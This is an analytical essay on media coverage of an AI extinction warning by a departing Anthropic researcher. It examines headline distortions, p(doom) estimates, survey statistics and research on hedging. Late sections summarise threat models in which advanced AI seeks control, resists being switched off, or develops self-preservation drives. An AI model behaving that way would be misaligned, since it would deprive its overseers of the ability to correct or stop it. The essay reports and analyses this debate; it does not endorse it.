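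Durante also wrote that Coxon had been a researcher at Anthropic for three years, just above a quotation in which Coxon divides those years between OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The error matters because much of the thread is his account of what colleagues say in private, and three years at the company would have made him a better witness to that. Other people made similar mistakes. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained of "lies" about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and suspected that some came from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. A careless reading of the post is enough to explain Durante's error.

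Durante's most confusing error concerns Hubinger, who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In a follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Durante reported this as a clarification that Hubinger "believes the possibility of human extinction is low". A reader would conclude that Hubinger had withdrawn his estimate.

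Hubinger withdrew nothing. He thought the risk from today's models was low but the total risk was above 10%, because of systems that nobody had yet built. Durante's summary left out which systems he meant, which made the danger look smaller, while the headline had made it look certain. This looks more like haste than a wish to frighten people. The next day, Megyn Kelly's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe Out Human Race* (2026) explained Hubinger's worry about self-improvement correctly, except that it narrowed "present models" to publicly available ones.

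### The same posts in other headlines

Less than two hours after Durante's story, Gilmour (2026), a colleague at Mediaite, wrote *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*. He restored the uncertainty with "May" in the headline and quoted "could" correctly in the text, but he still called the statement a "prediction" and linked the quotation to Durante's article.

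Several other outlets kept "could". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* came closest to the original, because "internal fears" indicates that people inside the industry hold the belief. Comic Sands' *Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Resigns Before Warning That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also kept the date, but attributed the claim to Coxon alone and called his thread an "alarming rant". In Britain, Williamson's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (2026) put the altered time limit inside the quotation marks.

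The Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS removed the uncertainty from Coxon's warning. The headline of its article *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns* quotes him as saying that "The scenario in which we all die is coming soon". According to the article, he told CNN that self-improving AI might arrive next year or the year after, and that this would begin a phase in which, as Hubinger had argued, there was "a chance that we could all die". Coxon added, "That is coming soon." He probably meant the phase, but the headline applies "soon" to the deaths and omits both "a chance" and "could". Translation may partly explain the change, since the article also gets Hubinger's name wrong, calling him "Owen Huebinger".

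Four of these six headlines kept a hedge, but only the one in Common Dreams made clear that Coxon was reporting other people's beliefs. Six headlines are too few to show how often headlines drop either one. Marcus, a critic of the warning, dropped a hedge too. The title of his essay denies that AI is going to kill everyone by 2030, but in his opening paragraph Coxon says only that humans "might not be here in five years".

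Journalists also merged Coxon's claim with Hubinger's. Coxon's post gave a date about four years away but no probability, while Hubinger estimated the probability within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which was not Hubinger's time limit. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed to Coxon a date that fits Hubinger's post. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) mistakenly called Hubinger the former employee. A reader of these stories might think that both men saw a chance above 10% by 2030, which neither had written.

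On PBS News Hour, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* presented Hubinger's personal estimate as a shared one. Hubinger had written "I personally think" before his figure, but Ramkumar quoted him as saying "We think". Hubinger's wording partly explains the change, because his previous sentence was about what "we" believe. But that sentence said only that AI "could" kill all humans and gave no number for his colleagues. During his seven minutes on air, Ramkumar also restored some of the uncertainty, explaining that researchers attach probabilities to different scenarios and are "not saying it's a high probability necessarily".

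The Associated Press weakened the claim. In the story that Fortune carried, Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believe it "could threaten human life" by the end of the decade. That phrase can describe a danger to only a few people, so a reader would not know that Coxon had meant a threat to everyone.

Even a headline that kept every hedge would leave out Coxon's reasons. Stanciuc thought those reasons worth restating, and pointed out that Coxon had called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) also found his main point, about the race between companies, subtler than his famous line.

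### What does "above 10% within the next decade" mean?

Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate of how likely human extinction is, not a measurement. When a weather forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rained on about a sixth of the days with that forecast. Hubinger may have thought hard about his estimate, but human extinction can happen only once, so no record of past cases can show that 10% is better than 2% or 40%.

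"Above 10%" is also a minimum. For a rough sense of scale, exactly 10% spread evenly over the decade is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. But Hubinger considers present models a low risk and fears what may follow recursive self-improvement, so on his view the chance should be well under 1% in a year without it and could be far higher afterwards.

People in the field informally call their own estimate of the probability that AI causes catastrophe their "p(doom)". According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% chance of catastrophe with the next generation of aircraft.

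The comparison is fair in that Boeing could support its number with flight records and Hubinger has nothing equivalent. But uncertainty about an estimate doesn't make the risk small, since the right figure could be well above 10% or well below it. Hubinger had also written that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" that AI could kill everyone, so people who took his words as a safety alarm understood him correctly.

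Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because people mean different things by "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Its highest estimate is 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the low end, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

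Amodei's estimate of 10–25% often appears beside Hinton's 10–20%, but Hinton's figure is for extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's as the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This catastrophic risk includes disasters that many people would survive.

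### How "half of AI researchers" came about

Surveys don't rely on one person's guess, but people shorten their results too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed published AI researchers several times. Its 2022 survey got 738 responses, some partial, from 17% of the people it contacted. In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that the survey had covered more than 700 academics and researchers, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI.

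That version combined two numbers, because AI Impacts had not asked every respondent every question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2022 results alongside those of a larger 2023 survey. In the table's first three questions, "disaster" means "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

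| What respondents estimated | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause the disaster | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
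| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

A median of 10% means that at least half of the people who answered gave 10% or more. In 2022, only the question about control had a median that high, and 162 people answered it, so the "half" of more than 700 researchers was about 80 people. The last question partly supports the claim, because 48% of the 559 people who answered it also gave at least 10%. But they were assuming that the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction.

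The essay did at least mention disempowerment. The shorter version, that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction, leaves it out, so a respondent who feared that people would survive but lose power over their future is counted as fearing extinction. The shorter version also generalizes from respondents to all AI researchers, though more than four in five of those AI Impacts contacted never replied. Their views may be similar to the respondents' views, but the survey can't show that.

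The wording of the question also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a disaster, so the estimate for it should be no higher than the estimate for AI advances in general, but it was higher in both years. Different people answered the two questions, but the same gap in both years suggests that the word "control" brought a frightening scenario to mind. A writer can accurately quote either 5% or 10% from the same survey.

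A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people who estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of 1 in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a similar result from college graduates and think that AI researchers' quantitative training might reduce the effect. They also accept that differences caused by wording are evidence against the accuracy of any of these averages.

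The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about it in January 2024 were variations on researchers seeing a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports a mean "extinction risk" of 14.4% within 100 years. Both numbers fit the same question, with 5% as the median answer. The mean is nearly three times as high because a minority gave very high estimates. Neither the headlines nor the 2025 paper mentions disempowerment.

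By then, "half" was out of date for the question about an extremely bad outcome, where the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance had fallen from 48% to 38%. It was still roughly right for the question about control, where the share was 51%. *An International Agreement* fits most of the detail into one sentence, reporting that 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI can outperform humans at every task. But the same paragraph opens by claiming "broad consensus" about the threat, although 62% of those respondents put the chance below 10%.

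Academics can misreport a survey as badly as journalists do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance, "the median expert answered 2061, and 10% answered 2026". But 2061 is the year by which the combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave such machines a 50% chance of existing. The 10% is probably also a probability, misreported as a share of experts.

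Low response rates are common in this field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its method by citing a newer and larger survey of AI researchers in which only 4% responded. Results also depend heavily on who is asked, and other recent figures come from quite different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience an adapted version of the first question in the table, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the question and answer format had changed slightly, so the result doesn't show that expert opinion has moved.

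### Where does the exaggeration start?

The best-known study of this question is about health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

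| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases from the scientists' own universities. Sumner and colleagues did not run an experiment, so they could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might independently overstate the same tempting result. They also measured exaggeration against the original paper, so they could not detect any in the paper itself. Similarly, comparing Mediaite's coverage with Coxon's thread shows what Mediaite added, but not whether Coxon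 had overstated something first.

Coxon probably overstated how widely the belief is held. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, without a "some" or a "many". In his next post, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes, which is hard to reconcile with all of them fearing extinction. Marcus thought the belief was common at the labs but presumably not universal. The Associated Press's "some" is also safer than Coxon's wording, though the rest of its sentence is too weak. Coxon also didn't hedge his forecast that these "will soon be superhuman systems". He may have left hedges out on purpose, given his complaint that executives soften their words for the press.

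Coxon doesn't seem to have supplied the word "will" in Durante's headline. He spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* before posting his thread, and the interview, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes him as worried that AI systems "could" spiral out of control and destroy humanity. His later interviews were mostly more guarded than the thread. He told CNN, for example, that current models were not intelligent enough to cause extinction. But he went further than the thread in suggesting that self-improvement might begin as early as next year and in comparing AI development to *Terminator*.

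Coxon gave his own estimate on *TMZ Live* on 11 September. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) reports that he put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies don't get things under control. The article's second paragraph attributes the estimate to Coxon and includes the probability, time limit and condition, but the headline above it reads "Here's How Much Time We Have!!!" A 10% chance of extinction over ten years leaves a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, and it doesn't give a date for extinction.

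## Do caveats cost a warning attention or trust?

A researcher who has seen a headline change "could" to "will" might leave out the "could" next time. The usual argument for dropping caveats is that editors and readers ignore careful warnings, and that people don't trust experts who sound unsure. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested both claims on health news, official statistics and climate science, but hardly at all on AI.

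### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Jensen's *Simplifying Science* (2007) noted that journalists routinely strip caveats from research news and that nobody knew how this affected readers. In an experiment published the next year, he gave 601 students news about cancer research that either mentioned or omitted the study's limitations. According to Gustafson and Rice's *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), students trusted the scientists and journalists more when the news mentioned the limitations, and did not rate the source's expertise significantly differently. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a later study by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, used four stories and 1,082 participants and found that caveats made readers less fatalistic. Gustafson and Rice record no rise in scepticism.

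These caveats described a study's weak points. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with a total of 4,249 people, that tested uncertainty about a figure. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Another group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement, instead of the range, that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

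Psychologists often report such results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Van der Bles and colleagues combined their four experiments and compared each kind of hedge with the figure alone.

| Effect on readers | Range beside the figure (*d*) | Vague sentence (*d*) |
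|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range barely reduced trust in the source. The vague sentence reduced trust more, possibly because readers could not tell how large the error might be. Some loss of trust in the figure is reasonable, as van der Bles and colleagues accept, because a reader who had never thought of an unemployment figure as uncertain has learned that it is. Someone giving a warning has more reason to worry about whether readers trust the source than whether they trust the figure.

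Doubling or halving the range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Adding only the word "estimated" affected neither how uncertain the figure seemed nor how much people trusted it. A range lowered trust in the number when it appeared without a central figure, but not when it appeared beside one. In the fourth experiment, about 1,050 people read about immigration, which divides Britons, and supporters and opponents of immigration reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

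The team then ran a field test on the BBC News website, which on 15 October 2019 randomly showed readers one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Of these readers, 1,531 answered a short survey. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, another as "an estimated 3.9%" and the third as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the range (*d* = 0.19), but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist did not change significantly. This supports the laboratory finding about ranges, but the test did not include the vague sentence.

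*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from a study of 10,519 people shown Covid-19 figures. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. These averages can hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants in research on environmental health risks took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

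### Disagreement between experts

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 papers containing 68 experiments and 38,947 participants. The findings looked contradictory until the two researchers sorted them by the kind of uncertainty the reader saw. They called an effect positive if seeing the uncertainty strengthened belief in the message, the credibility of its source or the intention to follow its advice. The examples in this table apply their categories to AI, and one paper can be counted more than once.

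| Kind of uncertainty | Example in an AI warning | Papers with a positive effect | Papers with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: a probability or range | There is a 10% chance | 7 | 0 |
| Deficient: a known gap in knowledge | Nobody has studied such a system yet | 6 | 7 |
| Scientific: later research may change the answer | This is the best estimate for now | 2 | 1 |
| Consensus: experts or findings conflict | Many researchers disagree | 0 | 17 |

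The results are a little less consistent than these counts suggest. Gustafson and Rice's detailed list includes a paper on chemical hazards in which ranges raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. It also includes one on electromagnetic fields in which readers who saw a dispute thought more highly of the state of scientific knowledge. Many of the experiments were also small.

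In seven of the 17 papers with negative results, the only negative effect listed is that readers saw the science, or their own opinion, as less certain. That is the correct conclusion if experts disagree. The other ten papers include more serious harm, such as weaker intentions to vaccinate and lower trust in the source.

Experiments that directly compared several kinds of uncertainty support the overall pattern. Gustafson and Rice tested all four kinds on 2,214 people in 2019. Only disagreement had negative effects, and only for climate change, not for food labelling or dangerous machinery. In a 2017 study by Jensen's group, mentioning limitations in cancer news had no significant effect on 880 adults, but mentioning disagreement increased backlash and fatalism about prevention.

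Gustafson and Rice suggest that the difference arises because readers learn from news of a dispute that some experts think a claim is wrong, whereas a range or a gap in knowledge doesn't contradict the claim. But more agreement doesn't persuade everybody. In a study of environmental policy that they describe, people who already trusted scientists supported a policy more when more experts agreed on it, but people who distrusted scientists supported it less, possibly because they suspected collusion. Someone who thinks AI companies invent dangers to win favourable rules might react the same way to a statement signed by all their chief executives.

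### Do newsrooms drop cautious stories?

Press officers once rarely used caveats, perhaps because they feared losing coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports that only 14% of press releases claiming cause and effect from correlational research included a suitable caveat. Yet 63% of the releases with one made the news, compared with 47% of those without. Among releases that gave health advice, 48% of those with a caveat made the news, compared with 56% of those without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Neither comparison shows whether caveats affect coverage, because press officers may add them more often to certain kinds of study.

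Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) added caveats to science news stories in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*. In their first experiment, 164 people read nine short stories, such as a report that testosterone reduces empathy. Some stories ended with a sentence in which the scientists called for more research, and some also explained why it was necessary. Across three experiments, caveats made the researchers seem more cautious, but readers found the stories just as interesting and easy to follow.

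In a fourth experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom decided which press releases to publish. Neither caveats nor qualified headlines affected their decisions, and the students who rejected a release rarely gave the caveat as a reason. The students weren't competing with other newspapers, however, so this is weaker evidence about working editors.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a trial with real news organisations. Nine British press offices sent them 312 health press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For one group, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, which for most studies meant words such as "may". For another, they proposed an explicit caveat about cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and the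 control group got a trivial change of wording. Press officers could refuse any suggestion. The team then examined the 2,257 news stories that resulted.

In the trial, press releases made the news 55% of the time whether or not the team had proposed claims that matched the evidence. This is weak evidence that caution doesn't reduce coverage, because most press officers had already begun to write cautiously without being asked. The headline matched the evidence in 76% of releases where the team had intervened and 70% of the others, so the trial compared two groups that were almost equally cautious.

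The contrast was larger for caveats, which appeared in 40% of the releases in the groups assigned them and 17% of the rest. News outlets covered 53% of the releases in the caveat groups and 56% of the others. If that 3-point drop were real and came entirely from the additional caveats, a caveat would lower a release's chance of coverage by about 13 percentage points (3 divided by 0.23). But the drop was not statistically significant. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by whether they contained a caveat, regardless of assigned group, 66% of those with caveats got coverage, compared with 52% of those without. That comparison has the same weakness as the earlier correlations. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate penalty for caveats, and the case that editors tolerate them depends at least as much on the mock newsroom.

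The trial is more informative about where a hedge is likely to survive. For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious if the press release's headline was cautious, compared with 23% if it was not. A separate caveat appeared in 20% of stories if the release contained one and in about 1% if it did not. A "may" in the release's headline therefore had a better chance of reaching readers than a separate caveat did. These comparisons are not randomised either, but the link is easy to believe because journalists write from the press release.

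### Social media

People can post on X without an editor's approval, but they rely on other users to spread their posts. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressing uncertainty hinders that spread. They collected posts about scientific findings from November 2017 to January 2023, when the site was still called Twitter, and used a language model to score each post's uncertainty. They ran the test on 2.16 million posts by 888,352 users.

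Posts that express more uncertainty are shared less. When someone's post was one standard deviation (the typical amount by which posts vary) more uncertain than their usual post, other users shared it about 4% less. People whose posts were generally more uncertain by the same measure got about 10% fewer shares. The 4% figure is more useful to a researcher choosing words, because people who habitually hedge may differ from others in many ways.

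Stavrova and colleagues then had ChatGPT write a confident and an uncertain version of ten posts and showed them to 292 people. Participants were less willing to share the uncertain versions (*d* = 0.22) and trusted them less (*d* = 0.39). But the two versions were extremes. One confident post said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids, while the uncertain version said that the probiotic "might potentially" do so. No version used a plain "may", so the experiment can't show whether one ordinary hedge makes people less willing to share or trust a post.

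A 4% loss is also tiny compared with the differences between actual warnings. Coxon's post, whose most quoted sentence contains the word "could", had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's.

### Experiments on AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have varied how certain or probable an AI extinction warning sounds. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 did not test this.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people become defensive when reminded of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. If they are right, removing the hedges from an extinction warning would not help much and might make it less effective. But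 the test compared topics, not degrees of certainty, so it can't confirm this.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that evidence may matter more than confidence. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants used dials to show their reactions to a script. The researchers had planned to start with people's everyday worries about AI and build up to catastrophe. They found that they also needed an example of actual harm before catastrophe seemed plausible, and used the Hugging Face incident. The example may not be the only reason catastrophe seemed more plausible, because the same round of testing introduced an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. That admission also prompted participants to bring up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

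*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how a Harvard audience estimated the risk before and after hearing Nate Soares, who argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction and then joined a 35-minute conversation. No second audience heard a more tentative talk, so the survey can't show whether the certainty of his wording affected the estimates.

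Only one of these studies, an AI Impacts survey of about 570 people, resembles a test of expert disagreement. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, an automated summary, people who saw counterarguments alongside the arguments for AI risk lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. People who saw no counterarguments were slightly more likely to raise their estimates, and the average increase was only 1.3%. Such a small change is hard to interpret because the answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

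*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is about the effect of describing AI in human terms, although its materials include a news story about Hinton's departure from Google.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI

Health and unemployment figures come from measurements. A BBC reader who wonders why the unemployment range runs from 3.7% to 4.1% can look up how the statisticians surveyed the workforce. An estimate of extinction risk is a personal judgement about the future, and van der Bles and colleagues limited their study to uncertainty about the present. Readers who find a range around an unemployment rate candid might see one around an extinction estimate as false precision. Some experts already object to extinction estimates altogether. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers,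 told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen.

Disagreement among experts is probably a bigger obstacle. "A 10% chance" is a technical hedge, the kind with the best record in Gustafson and Rice's review, but other experts put the chance near zero or near certainty. When The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, three said no. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, their answers were very different from the extinction warnings in the headlines. A journalist who wants a second opinion can easily find one that contradicts the first, so readers may hear about the dispute however carefully the researcher words the warning.

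In two experiments in Gustafson and Rice's review, with 714 and 2,167 participants, researchers warned readers in advance about misleading arguments, a method called "inoculation", and this kept claims of a dispute from making climate science seem less certain. Inoculation is fair when nearly all the experts agree and someone is pretending otherwise. But experts really do disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a researcher who taught readers to dismiss that disagreement would be misleading them.

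### Which hedges are worth keeping?

Putting "could" or "may" in the main claim seems to do little harm. Editors don't seem to mind it, it has a fair chance of surviving into the headline, and any loss of shares on social media is probably small. A sentence about the limits of the evidence also seems to do little harm, but most journalists will cut it, so anything essential should go in the claim itself. Giving a probability or range has the best record on trust, at least for measured quantities.

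Vague disclaimers such as "The risk could be higher or lower" are a worse choice, because they invite distrust without telling readers how much higher or lower. Mentioning that other experts disagree is probably the most damaging hedge. A researcher still has a good reason to include it, because readers who don't know about the dispute will mistake one person's estimate for the field's view.

Nobody has tested the hedges that matter most in AI warnings. These include conditions, such as "if companies build superintelligence before they can control it", and phrases that mark an estimate as personal, such as Hubinger's "I personally think". In experiments, van der Bles and colleagues got their best results from a central figure with a range around it, whereas Hubinger's estimate of "above 10%" has no central figure or upper limit.

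## Why is a dispute about AI risk reported as a quarrel between people?

Personalisation means reporting an issue through individuals and their motives or conflicts, with less attention to the arguments. A journalist can keep every hedge in a researcher's warning and still write mostly about the researcher. Within two days of Coxon's thread, the press had reported that he was 27, British and a former mathematics student, and that he had left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. Gizmodo noted that someone created a Wikipedia article about him the day after he posted.

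### Why a resignation makes news

Editors have far more stories than they can run, so they choose by rough criteria that media scholars call news values. A story has a better chance if it is new, surprising or frightening, or if it involves a conflict or a recognisable person. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years is frightening, but it isn't an event, and it changes little from day to day. A resignation happens on a particular day and sets an employee against an employer, so an editor can run it as news and give the risk as the reason for it.

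The July letter had more than 1,100 signatories but no central character, which may be part of why it drew less attention than one man's thread. But a central character isn't enough to attract wide attention, since Leike and Sharma also resigned as individuals and drew far smaller audiences.

Some headlines were almost entirely about Coxon himself, such as The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* and Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal*'s original report, which To Vima republished, was more restrained. It opened with the fear that labs are racing to build systems they can't control, and didn't mention Coxon's age and degree until the third paragraph.

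Short formats make the problem worse. Explaining why a machine might resist being switched off takes several minutes, but saying that a man has quit because he thinks everyone could die takes only a few seconds. Kurtz, who calls Coxon "adept at sound bites", quoted some of his television lines, including a million drones suddenly activating and "lights out" for humanity. Neither line explains how people would lose control of the drones or anything else. Coxon came closer to an explanation on Fox News, where he told Bret Baier that there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control" very intelligent systems, but a sentence that short can't include the proof.

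Reporters also struggle to judge whether a technical claim is true. Kurtz admits that the journalists covering AI "have little idea how serious that threat is", and asks how they could know when the experts disagree. A reporter can confirm with one phone call how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, but cannot confirm whether superintelligence would escape human control. Quoting two opponents is also safe, because a report that Hinton thinks it would and LeCun doesn't stays accurate whoever turns out to be right.

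Reporters' lack of technical knowledge excuses only part of this coverage. Much of Coxon's argument is about competition, which a business or political reporter can assess. Kurtz asks why Anthropic and OpenAI don't "hit the brakes on their own" if they are so worried. Samuel Marks, one of the colleagues who backed Coxon, had already given an answer. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors, Fortune (2026) reported. Reporters could have asked whether rival labs would keep an agreement to slow down and how anyone would detect cheating.

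### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, but he was back within a week. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put humanity's interests before investors' profits. Its defeat raised the publicly important question of who can restrain a frontier lab if its own board can't. Lichtenberg says that the press covered the affair as boardroom drama and that much of the public took it for an internal corporate matter. He cites no research on what the public thought, but a sudden firing followed by a staff revolt is easy to report as drama.

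The board had also given a personal reason for its decision. It announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and did not mention any danger from the company's AI. There may well have been a disagreement about risk to report, since Ilya Sutskever, who sat on that board, resigned from OpenAI the following May amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. But the board had not made an argument about risk in public, so journalists could hardly quote one.

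### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun make an even better pair of characters. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio. Journalists often call all three "godfathers of AI". Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%, while LeCun thinks it is close to zero. Readers who are told only that two old colleagues disagree don't learn why.

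Hinton argues that a system clever enough to plan will notice that having more control helps with almost any goal, and that people may be unable to take control back from something more intelligent than they are. LeCun replies that the desire for power comes from human evolution, not from intelligence, and that engineers will choose the goals and limits of the machines they build. He also thinks today's language models are far from the kind of intelligence Hinton fears.

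Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a machine would seek control even if nobody had designed it to. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that intelligent systems tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals. Hinton's and LeCun's prizes and friendship don't affect whether this idea is correct.

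### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about ideas of this kind. The experts rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. This table shows five of the statements.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
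|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

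People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to a second cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". LeCun is a well-known representative of the first view and Hinton of the second.

However, these are clusters of beliefs, not two camps of people. Since 77% of respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The beliefs were also only loosely linked. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A reporter who assumed that every expert shared either Hinton's views or LeCun's would misrepresent many of them.

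Many respondents knew little about the ideas they were judging. Field found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, was unknown or known only by name to 58%. Of the roughly 25 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

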